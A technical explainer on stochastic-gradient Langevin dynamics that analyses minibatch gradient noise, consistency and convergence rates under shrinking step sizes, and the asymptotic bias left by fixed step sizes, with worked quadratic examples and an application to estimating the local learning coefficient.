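# Minibatch gradient noise and the consistency of stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics

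## What is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, and where does minibatch noise enter it?

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior distribution while reading only a small random subset of the data, a minibatch, at each step. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, built it from two older methods. Stochastic gradient descent fits a model by stepping along minibatch gradients. Langevin dynamics samples from a distribution by adding Gaussian noise to full-data gradient steps. SGLD adds Gaussian noise to minibatch gradient steps, so its path contains both the noise added on purpose and the noise that comes as a side effect of choosing minibatches at random.

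Suppose a model has d adjustable parameters, collected in a vector w, and assigns probability p(x|w) to a data point x. Given n data points and a prior density p(w), Bayes' rule makes the posterior density proportional to p(w) times the product of the n probabilities p(x_i|w). People usually want an average over the posterior, such as the model's mean prediction, the variance of a parameter or the mean loss. That average is an integral over d dimensions, which is impractical to compute directly for all but small models. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead estimate it by running a random walk whose long-run distribution is the posterior and averaging the quantity along the walk. The standard versions are slow because they read all n data points at every step.

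### From a diffusion to an algorithm

Write ℓ_i(w) = −log p(x_i|w) for the loss on example i, L_n(w) for the mean of the n losses, and

U(w) = nβL_n(w) − log p(w).

The target density is proportional to exp(−U(w)). The number β is an inverse temperature: β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller β weakens the influence of the data. The Langevin diffusion for this target is the continuous-time random process

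dw = −½∇U(w) dt + dB,

where B is standard Brownian motion. The gradient term pulls w towards high density and the Brownian term scatters it. For well-behaved targets the two balance, and the process settles into exactly the target distribution, exponentially fast under conditions that Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, cite from earlier work.

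A computer has to take finite steps. The simplest scheme (Euler–Maruyama) freezes the gradient for a short time ε and moves by

Δw = −(ε/2)∇U(w) + √ε η,

with η a fresh vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is full-gradient Langevin sampling, which many papers call the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. The term √ε η is the injected noise, and its covariance is εI, where I is the identity matrix. Conventions differ here, which is a nuisance when comparing formulas: Shaw and Whalley (2025), in *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, for instance, use a step h with noise √(2h) η, so their h equals ε/2.

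Two things in this scheme still call for a pass over the whole dataset. One is the gradient. The other is the Metropolis–Hastings test, an accept-or-reject decision after each step that would remove the error due to finite ε. SGLD drops the test and estimates the gradient from a minibatch B of b examples:

Δw = −(ε/2)[(nβ/b) Σ_{i∈B} ∇ℓ_i(w) − ∇log p(w)] + √ε η.

The factor n/b scales the minibatch sum to the size of the full dataset, so the bracket is an unbiased estimate of ∇U(w). Each step now requires b per-example gradients instead of n.

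In Welling and Teh's version, β is 1 and the step size ε_t shrinks during the run. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the chain can travel any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum. The weighted mean Σε_t f(w_t)/Σε_t then estimates the posterior average of a quantity f. The mean is weighted because the small steps late in the run produce strongly correlated samples, which an unweighted mean would count too heavily.

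### The two noises in one step

Let L_B(w) be the mean loss on the minibatch, and let ξ(w) = ∇L_B(w) − ∇L_n(w) be the minibatch gradient noise. One SGLD step is then

Δw = −(ε/2)∇U(w) + √ε η − (ε/2)nβ ξ(w),

that is, drift plus injected noise plus minibatch noise. If Σ(w) denotes the covariance of the single-example gradients ∇ℓ_i(w) across the dataset, the mean of b independent draws has covariance Σ(w)/b. The factor (ε/2)nβ enters the covariance squared, so the minibatch term contributes

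(ε²/4)(nβ)²Σ(w)/b

against εI from the injected noise. Dividing one by the other leaves ε(nβ)²Σ(w)/(4b).

Halving the step size or doubling the batch size halves the ratio of minibatch-noise variance to injected-noise variance, so minibatch noise becomes negligible in the limit as the step size shrinks. Doubling the dataset with everything else fixed multiplies the ratio by four, because the posterior depends on the sum of the losses and the algorithm has to scale a small batch up to a larger sum. Injected noise is the same in every direction and at every w, whereas the covariance of minibatch noise is proportional to Σ(w), so minibatch noise is large along directions in which the per-example gradients differ widely and zero along directions in which they are all equal.

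Welling and Teh turned the ratio into a practical test. They estimate Σ(w) from the current batch, take its largest eigenvalue λ_max (unrelated to the learning coefficient λ below), and treat the chain as sampling from the posterior only once ε n² λ_max(Σ)/(4b) is far below 1. Near the posterior mode of a well-behaved model, n times Σ approximates the inverse of the posterior covariance, so the largest step size that passes the test is proportional to b/n times the smallest posterior variance. A random walk with that step size needs on the order of n/b steps to cross the posterior, which is a full pass over the data. Welling and Teh concede that the method is "not a silver bullet", but recommend it for its convenience, since the user can move from optimisation to sampling without changing the update rule.

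In their smallest experiment, Welling and Teh fitted a mixture of two Gaussians with two unknown parameters to 100 data points. They used a batch size of 1 and made 10,000 sweeps through the data while ε fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the prefactor ε n²/(4b) fell from 25 to 0.25. Their plot of both variances shows that minibatch noise was larger early in the run and injected noise was larger later. The samples closely reproduced the two-peaked posterior. The experiment confirms the scaling, but the accuracy is little evidence about large models because the problem has only two parameters and the run made 100 sweeps for every data point.

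### How the batches are drawn

The covariance is Σ(w)/b when the algorithm draws the b examples with replacement, so that the same example can appear twice in a batch. If it draws them without replacement, the gradient estimate is still unbiased and its covariance shrinks to Σ(w)(n − b)/(b(n − 1)), as Shaw and Whalley show for the total variance. The noise disappears when b = n, but in most applications the reduction is negligible. With 500 examples out of 100,000, it is about half a per cent.

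How successive batches are related matters more. Under the scheme that Shaw and Whalley call Robbins–Monro, each step draws a fresh batch from the whole dataset. Under random reshuffling, the algorithm shuffles the data, cuts them into n/b batches, uses each once, and shuffles again. Each reshuffled batch gives an unbiased gradient estimate on its own, but not given the current parameters, because those depend on the batches already used in the epoch and the next batch must come from the remaining data. The noise from successive batches therefore tends to cancel. Welling and Teh mention this negative correlation in passing and say that it does not affect their limiting argument. At a fixed step size, however, it changes the size of the error, so a formula that assumes fresh batches may not describe code that reshuffles.

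### Four kinds of error

Averages computed with SGLD can have several kinds of error, which have separate names in the literature. A sampler is consistent if its averages converge to the true posterior averages as the number of steps goes to infinity. Teh and colleagues proved that SGLD with shrinking step sizes is consistent, under assumptions on the target and the gradient noise.

Monte Carlo variance measures how much estimates vary between finite runs. It falls as the runs get longer, but slowly if successive samples are strongly correlated.

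Asymptotic bias is the error that remains however long the run, and a fixed step size normally leaves some. Part of it is discretisation error, which comes from replacing the diffusion with finite steps and would occur even with exact gradients. Minibatch noise causes the rest. A longer run therefore brings the average closer to a slightly wrong value, so a run that looks stable may still be biased.

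### The learning coefficient and its estimator

One application leans hard on the accuracy of such averages, and the quantity it averages is the loss itself. Neural networks usually have degenerate minima, where the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) is singular and the loss stays flat along some directions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure the degeneracy by volume. Let L(w) be the expected loss over the whole data distribution, w* a local minimum of it, and V(δ) the volume of the parameters near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than δ. As δ goes to zero,

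V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1),

with a constant c, a positive integer m (the multiplicity, equal to 1 in simple cases) and an exponent λ. That exponent is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose the model has a single parameter w. If the loss is w², the parameters with loss below δ fill the interval from −√δ to √δ, which has length 2δ^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2δ^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. The second minimum is flatter, and its volume shrinks more slowly as δ decreases. At any regular minimum in d dimensions, λ is d/2, whatever the curvature. Degenerate minima have a smaller λ. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives the example of a small neural network with three parameters whose λ is 3/4, where a regular model would have 3/2.

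Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space of millions of dimensions, so the estimate comes from sampling. Lau and colleagues sample from the tempered local posterior, with density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The Gaussian factor takes the place of the prior and holds the chain near w*, more tightly for larger γ. The loss-average estimator is then

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

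where E is the average over the tempered local posterior.

The mean loss reveals the volume exponent λ through the distribution of the rescaled excess loss, s = nβ(L(w) − L(w*)). To see this, we ignore the difference between L_n and L, the Gaussian factor and the multiplicity. The volume of parameter space below a given excess grows like s^λ, so the amount at excess s is proportional to s^(λ−1). The sampler weights this by e^(−s), so s follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean is λ. For the loss w², the sampler's density is proportional to exp(−nβw²), a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ), so the mean of s = nβw² is 1/2.

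The temperature deals with the step that this sketch ignores. L_n comes from a finite sample, so its landscape differs randomly from that of L, and at β = 1 those differences are large enough to distort the answer. Watanabe proved that for β = β₀/log n, with β₀ a positive constant,

E[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n/β₀ + U_n √(λ log n/(2β₀)) + a bounded remainder,

where w₀ minimises L and U_n is a random variable with mean zero. Subtract nL_n(w₀), multiply by β, and λ appears with an error that shrinks as n grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate the theorem for the local coefficient: the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, and if the model can represent the true distribution its variance is at most λβ₀/(2 log n) to leading order. The logarithm makes for slow progress. At n = 10⁶ and β₀ = 1, a true λ of 100 comes with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9.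 The bias shrinks slowly too. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, quotes Watanabe's expansion of the expected value with a remainder of constant order, which after division by log n leaves a bias of order 1/log n.

All of this concerns exact posterior averages. Watanabe also assumes a compact parameter set, a log-likelihood ratio that is analytic in w, and a bound on how much that ratio can vary relative to its mean. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the Gaussian factor does not confine w to a compact set. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient recovered with this factor equals λ for suitable γ, citing their experiments as support.

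Those experiments give an idea of the noise ratio in practice. They used deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity and whose learning coefficients are known from theory, so estimates can be checked. For the smallest networks, n was 100,000, b was 500 and ε was 5×10⁻⁷, so nβ is about 8,700 and the prefactor ε(nβ)²/(4b) is about 0.019. For networks of around 100 million parameters, n was a million and ε was 2×10⁻⁸, which gives a prefactor of about 0.052. Tempering makes these prefactors much smaller than they would be at β = 1, where the first would be 2.5. The noise ratio also depends on Σ(w), which varies with w. The training labels were exactly the outputs of the network at w*, so every single-example gradient is zero there, and the minibatch noise builds up only as the chain moves away.

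Minibatch noise enters the estimator through both the gradients and the recorded losses. Gradient noise changes which parameters the chain visits, so the average runs over SGLD's own stationary distribution, which is not quite the tempered local posterior. Computing L_n(w) at every visited point would take the full pass over the data that SGLD is meant to avoid, so Lau and colleagues reuse the minibatch loss L_B(w) already computed for the gradient, and compute only L_n(w*) on the whole dataset. Each recorded loss therefore carries evaluation noise, which the formula multiplies by nβ. Their pseudocode records the loss before updating w, so with fresh independent batches, w does not depend on the current batch and this noise averages to zero. In practice, they shuffle the data once and cycle through a fixed sequence of batches. A chain of 10,000 steps on the smaller datasets goes through that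 sequence 50 times, and from the second pass on, every batch has already influenced the parameters at which its loss is recorded.

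## Why does the sampler converge when the step size shrinks to zero?

Shrinking the step size to zero removes both parts of the asymptotic bias: the discretisation error and the effect of minibatch noise. SGLD can then be consistent, provided the steps do not shrink so fast that the chain stops moving. Welling and Teh argued this informally, and Teh and colleagues later proved it and showed how slowly the error falls.

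### Welling and Teh's argument

The injected noise has a standard deviation proportional to √ε, where ε is the step size, while the minibatch noise has one proportional to ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the injected noise by a factor of 10 and the minibatch noise by a factor of 100. The discretisation error also vanishes, so a Metropolis–Hastings test would accept almost every step and the algorithm can omit it. When Welling and Teh reduced ε from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁸ on their two-parameter mixture model, the rejection rate fell towards zero.

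A chain with smaller steps needs more of them to cover the same distance, so errors that are small in each step could add up. Welling and Teh therefore pick a small number ε₀ and divide the run into blocks of consecutive steps whose step sizes sum to ε₀. Late in the run, each block contains many steps. The injected noise in a block has total variance ε₀, regardless of the number of steps. The variance of the total minibatch noise is proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes, which is at most ε₀ times the largest step size in the block and so goes to zero. If the parameters barely move within a block, the gradient terms add up to one gradient step of size ε₀. The whole block then acts like a single step of full-gradient Langevin sampling.

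The two step-size conditions, an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, come from the theory of stochastic optimisation, where the second makes an optimiser settle at the mode instead of fluctuating around it. For steps proportional to k^(−a), where k counts the steps, the conditions require 1/2 < a ≤ 1. But a sampler is supposed to keep fluctuating, so it is not obvious why it should need a finite sum of squares.

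Welling and Teh call this "an intuitive argument", and it has gaps. A Langevin chain with fixed step ε₀ has its own discretisation bias, so ε₀ would have to shrink too. Their bound on the error within a block is of order ε₀, which is small compared with the injected noise but as large as the gradient step, and a drift error of that size would change the stationary distribution. (A more careful estimate gives ε₀^(3/2), since the parameters move by only about √ε₀ within a block.) The argument also doesn't rule out the chain moving into regions where the gradients and their noise are enormous.

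### The theorem and its assumptions

Teh and colleagues assume that the step sizes decrease to zero and have an infinite sum, but they do not require the squared step sizes to have a finite sum. The gradient estimate must be unbiased and use independent randomness at every step. Random reshuffling breaks this independence, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

The other assumptions keep the chain from escaping. They use a Lyapunov function V(w), a smooth function that is at least 1 and grows to infinity far from the centre, and so measures how far out the chain is. Writing π for the target density, the drift must pull V down wherever V is large:

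½ ∇V(w)·∇log π(w) ≤ −αV(w) + c, with positive constants α and c.

The squared length of ∇log π must be at most a constant multiple of V. The noise in the gradient estimate must satisfy a similar bound that also limits its higher moments, so that rare batches with huge gradients cannot make the chain diverge. Because V must have bounded second derivatives, it can grow at most quadratically, so ∇log π can grow at most linearly.

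The limit on the gradient prevents the chain from overshooting by more at each step, a failure that the continuous diffusion does not have. For a target proportional to exp(−w⁴), an example that Teh and colleagues cite from earlier work, the gradient always points towards zero. Before noise is added, one step moves w to w(1 − 2εw²). If |w| is larger than 1/√ε, the chain lands on the other side of zero, further out than it began, and the next step overshoots by more.

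Teh and colleagues verify their assumptions for a Gaussian model and for logistic regression with a Gaussian prior. Heavy-tailed targets usually violate these assumptions because the pull towards the centre weakens far from it. They add that their analysis does not cover many high-dimensional or multimodal problems. Neural networks raise further difficulties related to degenerate minima.

Let T_K = ε₁ + … + ε_K be the total simulated time after K steps. As K grows, Welling and Teh's step-weighted average of a function f converges, with probability one, to the posterior average of f. The function can be unbounded, but it can grow no faster than a certain power of V. That power depends on how many moments of the gradient noise are controlled.

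The proof follows a smooth test function g along the chain. In one step, g changes on average by ε_k Ag(w) plus a remainder of at most a constant times ε_k^(3/2), where A is the generator of the Langevin diffusion, the operator that gives the average rate of change of g along the diffusion. The proof then sums these changes over the run and divides by T_K, the sum of the step sizes. The total change in g is bounded, so it goes to zero after the division, and the random fluctuations average out. The remainders are bounded by a constant times a weighted average of √ε_k, which goes to zero because ε_k does. The long-run average of Ag is therefore zero for every such g, and the posterior is the only distribution with that property. Minibatch noise has mean zero, so it doesn't affect the main term and first appears, squared, in the part of the remainder proportional to ε_k².

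Teh and colleagues also proved a version of the block argument. They fix a stretch of simulated time and divide it into ever finer steps. If the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, the whole SGLD path converges in distribution to a path of the Langevin diffusion.

### How fast the error falls

The central limit theorem in the same paper describes the error that remains after many steps. It needs more moments of the gradient noise, and it needs a smooth solution h of the Poisson equation Ah = f − E[f], where E[f] is the posterior average. The error of the weighted average then has two parts:

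- a random part, approximately Gaussian with variance σ²/T_K, where σ² is the posterior average of ‖∇h‖²;
- a bias of μ(Σε_k²)/T_K, where the constant μ depends on f, the target and the gradient noise.

The variance σ² is the same for batches of one example as for the full dataset. To leading order, minibatch noise affects only the bias, so it does not affect the limiting distribution if the steps shrink fast enough for the random part to dominate the bias. This comparison is per step, and a full-data step takes n/b times as much computation.

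For steps k^(−a) with a < 1, the total time T_K grows like K^(1−a), so the standard error falls like K^(−(1−a)/2). When a < 1/2, the sum of the squared steps grows like K^(1−2a), and dividing it by T_K gives a bias of order K^(−a). A larger a reduces the bias faster but leaves less simulated time to average over. The two errors balance when a = (1−a)/2, which gives a = 1/3. Both are then of order K^(−1/3), which is slower than the K^(−1/2) rate of ordinary Monte Carlo.

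| Exponent a | Standard error | Bias | Factor by which K must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | K^(−0.4) | K^(−0.2) | 32 |
| 1/3 | K^(−1/3) | K^(−1/3) | 8 |
| 0.55 | K^(−0.225) | K^(−0.45) | about 22 |
| 0.9 | K^(−0.05) | K^(−0.1) | about a million |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | K^(−1/2) | none | 4 |

The theorem in the journal version by Teh and colleagues gives an error that falls like K^(−1/3) after K steps, so the mean squared error falls like K^(−2/3). The abstract instead gives K^(−1/3) as the rate for the mean squared error, but their simulation agrees with the theorem. They ran SGLD on a Gaussian model with 100 data points, batches of 10 and six step-size exponents a between 0.1 and 0.5. The mean squared error fell fastest near a = 1/3, with a measured slope of about 2/3. This is an easy test because the gradient noise in that model does not depend on w.

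The slow K^(−1/3) rate comes from the Euler–Maruyama scheme's crude approximation of the diffusion, not from the minibatches. Lamberton and Pagès (2002), in *Recursive computation of the invariant distribution of a diffusion*, had already studied decreasing steps with exact gradients, and the best rate they found for polynomial schedules was also K^(−1/3). That rate drops to K^(−1/4) if the injected noise, unlike Gaussian noise, has a non-zero third moment. Chen, Ding and Carin (2016), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators*, kept minibatch gradients but combined a second-order scheme with stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of SGLD that adds momentum. They obtained a mean squared error of order K^(−4/5), which corresponds to an error of K^(−2/5).

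### Why the squares need not have a finite sum

The best schedule, a = 1/3, violates Welling and Teh's condition that the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The squares are k^(−2/3), and their sum over K steps grows roughly like 3K^(1/3). An optimiser with this schedule has no guarantee of settling, because the minibatch noise accumulated over the run has infinite variance. For a time average to converge, Σε_k² only has to be small relative to T_K, the sum of the step sizes, which is about 1.5K^(2/3). The ratio is about 2K^(−1/3), which goes to zero. In general, Σε_k²/T_K is a weighted average of the step sizes, so it goes to zero whenever the step sizes do.

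Welling and Teh used a = 0.55 in their mixture experiment, just inside the range their conditions allow. At the other end, a = 1, the total time grows only like log K, and the error shrinks only like 1/√(log K). Halving the error of a 1,000-step run would then take about 10¹² steps.

Their weighting of the samples by step size has a smaller effect than the choice of exponent. The consistency theorem covers only weights that shrink to zero, which excludes the plain average. Pei and Xu (2025), in *Functional central limit theorem for Euler-Maruyama scheme with decreasing step sizes*, treat the plain average for exact gradients and exponents between 1/2 and 1. It has the same rate as the weighted average, but comparing the two limit theorems shows that its variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − a²). That is 43 per cent more variance at a = 0.55 and more than five times as much at a = 0.9.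 Pei and Xu require slightly more than square-summable steps, but they attribute this to the limited smoothness of the Poisson solution for the broad class of functions they allow. For a = 1, they conjecture from simulations that the plain average has no central limit theorem.

### How long until minibatch noise is negligible?

Suppose the data are 100,000 numbers with variance 1, and the model is a Gaussian with known variance 1, unknown mean w and a flat prior. The gradient of the loss on example i is w − x_i, so Σ = 1 at every w. With b = 100 and β = 1, the ratio of minibatch-noise variance to injected-noise variance is

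ε(nβ)²Σ/(4b) = 2.5×10⁷ ε,

which reaches 1% at ε = 4×10⁻¹⁰. The posterior variance is 10⁻⁵. A first step of ε₁ = 10⁻⁵ is therefore reasonable, since the injected noise then moves the chain by about one posterior standard deviation. The noise ratio at that point is 250, so the step size has to fall by a factor of 25,000.

Under the schedule ε₁k^(−a), reducing the ratio to 1% takes 25,000^(1/a) steps, which is 1.6×10¹³ at a = 1/3 and about 10⁸, or 100,000 passes through the data, at a = 0.55. Tempering with β = 1/log n reduces these counts considerably. If the first step again equals the variance of the posterior, which is now wider, the ratio starts at about 22. Reaching 1% then takes 10¹⁰ steps at a = 1/3 and 1.2 million at a = 0.55.

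The faster schedule brings the noise ratio down to 1% sooner, but its average ratio over the run is higher at that point. At β = 1, the step-weighted mean is 2% for a = 1/3 and about 26% for a = 0.55, because the large early steps still carry much of the weight in the faster schedule. In this model, the sampled variance is too large by roughly the same fraction. Welling and Teh's advice to start collecting samples only once the ratio is small avoids this problem but discards most of the simulated time. The chain is also very slow by then. At ε = 4×10⁻¹⁰, it takes about 50,000 steps, or 50 passes through the data, to decorrelate from its earlier position.

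### Finite runs, and why practitioners fix the step size

None of these theorems gives a number of steps after which the answer is good, so consistency can mean little in practice. The same Gaussian model satisfies every assumption, so the theorem guarantees convergence for the schedule ε_k = k^(−1/3) with no scaling factor. But at β = 1, the first step multiplies the distance from the posterior mean by about 50,000. The distance keeps growing until ε_k falls below 4×10⁻⁵, which takes 1.6×10¹³ steps. Double-precision arithmetic would overflow within the first hundred steps.

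Even a stable chain has to simulate enough time for the diffusion to explore the target. If the posterior has two separated peaks and the diffusion rarely crosses between them, σ² is large, so the simulated time T_K must also be large. At a = 1/3, making T_K 100 times as large takes 1,000 times as many steps.

Teh and colleagues say that their results are not necessarily informative about finite computing budgets, where SGLD might save work. Their evidence on that question comes from a simulated logistic regression with three parameters, 1,000 data points and batches of 30. They compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses full gradients and an accept-or-reject test. SGLD had the smaller error during the first few passes through the data, although its error must be larger in the long run. However, they tuned SGLD's step-size schedule by measuring the mean squared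 error over 512 runs, which a user cannot do without knowing the right answer.

There are estimates of the computation needed to reach a stated accuracy, but they assume a fixed step size. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, find that full-gradient sampling can require less computation than minibatch sampling only when n is below 1/τ, where τ is the target root-mean-square error, and the batch is a small enough part of the data. They ignore constants in this comparison and assume that every single-example gradient pulls the chain inwards, which is much stronger than the Lyapunov condition.

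In practice, most people stop shrinking the step size at some point or keep it fixed from the start. Lau and colleagues used a fixed step size throughout each of the learning-coefficient runs described earlier. Welling and Teh noted that the chain mixes more slowly as the steps shrink, and suggested holding ε constant once the rejection rate would be negligible. A shrinking schedule also has more settings to tune.

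Fixing the step size need not worsen the convergence rate either. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, in *Exploration of the (Non-)Asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, bound the mean squared error of a run of K steps of fixed size ε by a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε). The bound is smallest when ε is proportional to K^(−1/3), which makes it of order K^(−2/3), the same as for the best decreasing schedule. Someone who knows the length of the run in advance can therefore use a single step size and increase the error by at most a constant factor.

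## What bias remains when the step size is fixed?

With a fixed step size, the chain converges to a stationary distribution that is usually somewhat wider than the posterior. Finite steps upset the balance between drift and noise that keeps the Langevin diffusion at the posterior, because the chain uses the gradient from the start of each step throughout that step, while the diffusion's drift changes continuously. Minibatch noise adds more spread, which the drift does not offset. Both effects can be calculated exactly for a quadratic loss.

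### The quadratic case

Take a model with one parameter, a flat prior and the loss L_n(w) = aw²/2, so that the target is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(nβa). Suppose that the single-example gradients have variance s at every w, and that each step draws a fresh batch of b examples with replacement. One SGLD step is then

w′ = (1 − x)w + √ε η − (ε/2)nβ ξ, with x = εnβa/2.

The number x is the fraction of the distance to the minimum that the gradient removes in one step. The chain is stable for x between 0 and 2, and for small x it takes about 1/x steps to forget where it was. The three terms on the right are uncorrelated, so their variances add. In the stationary distribution, the variance V is the same before and after a step:

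V = (1 − x)²V + ε + ε²(nβ)²s/(4b).

Collecting the terms in V on the left gives V(2x − x²), and 2x − x² equals εnβa(1 − εnβa/4). Dividing through,

V = [1 + ε(nβ)²s/(4b)] / [nβa(1 − εnβa/4)].

As ε goes to zero, V approaches the correct value 1/(nβa). At any other stable step size, V is too large because minibatch noise adds the second term in the numerator, which is the ratio of minibatch-noise variance to injected-noise variance, and discretisation error reduces the denominator. The mean of the chain is correct at every stable step size.

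If the model is well specified, meaning that it contains the true distribution of the data, then s = a near the true parameter. The variance of the derivative of the log-likelihood and its average curvature are both equal to the Fisher information there. Minibatch noise then multiplies the variance by 1 + nβx/(2b), and discretisation multiplies it by 1/(1 − x/2). Together they make V exceed the correct variance by the fraction

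(1 + nβ/b) · x/(2 − x).

In the bracket, the 1 comes from discretisation and nβ/b comes from minibatch noise, so minibatch noise contributes nβ/b times as much bias as discretisation. (If s and a differ, the factor is nβs/(ab).) With n = 100,000, β = 1/log n and b = 512, the factor is about 17. V is then 1.09 times the correct variance at x = 0.01, with discretisation adding 0.5% and minibatch noise 8.5%, and 1.95 times the correct variance at x = 0.1. Without tempering, the factor would be 195, and V would be nearly double the correct variance even at x = 0.01. The factor also grows with n if b and β stay the same.

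The bias is first order in ε because each step adds a second-order error, and these errors accumulate before they decay. If the chain starts from exactly the right distribution, one step raises the variance by a fraction (1 + nβ/b)x². The drift removes a fraction of about 2x of any existing excess at each step, so the excess grows until the two effects balance, at about (1 + nβ/b)x/2.

In several dimensions, if the Hessian and the noise covariance have the same eigenvectors, the formula holds along each eigenvector with its own a and s. The steepest directions have the largest x and so the largest relative bias. All directions share the same ε, which is a problem when their curvatures differ widely. If ε gives x = 0.01 in the steepest direction, then a direction with a thousandth of the curvature has x = 0.00001. The variance in that direction is almost unbiased, but the chain needs about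 100,000 steps to decorrelate along it.

### The first-order expansion for other targets

Vollmer and colleagues derived the same split for smooth targets in general. They compare the effect of one SGLD step on a quantity f with the effect of running the diffusion for a time ε. The two agree to first order in ε and differ at second order. A unit of simulated time contains 1/ε steps, so the accumulated difference is of first order:

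long-run SGLD average of f − posterior average of f = ε(D + M) + a remainder of order ε².

D is the discretisation term, which is the same for full-gradient Langevin sampling. M is the minibatch term. To write it down, let u(w, t) be the expected value of f after the diffusion has run for a time t from w. Then

M = ((nβ)²/(8b)) ∫₀^∞ E[tr(Σ(w)∇²u(w, t))] dt,

where E is the posterior average and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Vollmer and colleagues write out the one-dimensional version.

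The second derivative of u appears because zero-mean noise changes the expected value of a function only if the function is curved. The mean was correct in the quadratic case because, for f = w, u stays linear in w and M is therefore zero. For f = w², the second derivative of u is 2exp(−nβat), and the integral gives M = nβs/(4ab), which agrees with the exact formula. D is 1/4, so discretisation adds ε/4 to the variance regardless of the curvature.

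The expansion requires the gradient of the log-density to have bounded derivatives of every order, and the drift to pull the chain inwards at least in proportion to its distance from the centre. Vollmer and colleagues also assume that the discrete chain settles into a single stationary distribution. They use the formula for M to design a modified SGLD that injects less noise, which cancels the minibatch term to first order.

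Vollmer and colleagues work through the estimation of a Gaussian mean with a Gaussian prior, which leads to the same recursion as above. They plot the asymptotic bias for 1,000 data points with batches of 10, batches of 200 and full gradients, and the bias is smallest with full gradients. If the algorithm draws each batch without replacement and β = 1, the formula for the relative excess variance simplifies to (n/b)·x/(2 − x). At x = 0.05, which they use for their finite runs, the sampled variance is about 3.6 times the correct one with batches of 10. It is 13% too large with batches of 200 and 2.6% too large with all the data. In the finite runs, smaller batches reduced the error faster per pass through the data at first, but it then levelled off at a higher value.

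### Bias against variance

A smaller step size ε reduces the bias, but the same number of steps then covers less simulated time, so the Monte Carlo variance rises. For a run of K steps, Vollmer and colleagues bound the bias by a constant times ε + 1/(Kε), where the second term is the remaining effect of the starting point. The K^(−1/3) rule for the step size comes from their corresponding bound on the mean squared error. The dataset and the batch size affect only the constants, so the bounds give the rates but not the step size to use.

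The quadratic model supplies the constants. Suppose the chain estimates the posterior variance by averaging w² over K steps, starting from its stationary distribution. For small x, and with Gaussian minibatch noise, the relative mean squared error is approximately

[(1 + nβ/b)x/2]² + 2/(Kx).

The first term is the squared bias, and the second is the Monte Carlo variance. The values of w² stay correlated for about 1/x steps, so the run contains only about Kx independent values. The sum is smallest at x³ = 4/[K(1 + nβ/b)²]. With the numbers used above and K = 10,000, the best x is about 0.011 and the typical error is 17%. With a million steps, the best x is 0.0023 and the error is 3.6%, so a hundred times as much computation reduces the error by a factor of less than five.

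Vollmer and colleagues checked the rates numerically for their Gaussian example. They searched for the settings that estimate the second moment to a given root-mean-square error τ with the least computation. The number of steps grew like τ^(−3.03) and the step size shrank like τ^(0.95), close to the exponents −3 and 1 that the bound implies. As τ decreased, the best batch size increased until it reached the whole dataset, and SGLD lost its advantage over full gradients.

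In the quadratic model, larger batches help less than the factor nβ/b might suggest. Doubling b halves the minibatch bias, so the step can be twice as long, but each step reads twice as much data. While minibatch noise dominates, the error for a given amount of data read is almost independent of b. Majka and colleagues argue against an earlier claim of this kind and conclude that the computation SGLD needs depends heavily on batch size. Their formula supports both claims in different ranges. The computation is proportional to b when discretisation dominates, but it hardly changes with b when minibatch noise dominates and the batches are a small part of the data.

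### Why longer runs and more chains do not reveal the bias

If x stays at 0.01 and the run is extended to a million steps, the estimated variance will be 1.09 times the correct value, with a standard error of about 0.015. The bias is six standard errors, but the output contains no sign of it. A hundred independent chains of 10,000 steps give the same answer with the same apparent precision. Majka and colleagues, who average over many independent chains, split the mean squared error into a variance that is inversely proportional to the number of chains and a squared bias that depends on the step size and batch size.

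Common convergence checks compare several chains, or the early and late parts of one chain. They do not detect this bias, because chains with the same settings share the same wrong stationary distribution. Effective sample size, which uses the autocorrelation to estimate how many independent draws a run is equivalent to, is even misleading as a guide to the step size. Larger steps make the chain decorrelate faster, so the effective sample size rises as the bias grows. In the quadratic example, a chain with x = 0.1 produces effective samples ten times as fast as one with x = 0.01, but its stationary variance is nearly twice the correct value.

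*Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015) shows this on Welling and Teh's two-peaked mixture posterior. The experiment ran 50 independent SGLD sequences of 1,000 steps for each of several step sizes, with batches of 5. Effective sample size was highest at the largest step size tested, but its sample was far too spread out. The smallest step size gave a sample that was far too narrow because the chain had hardly moved.

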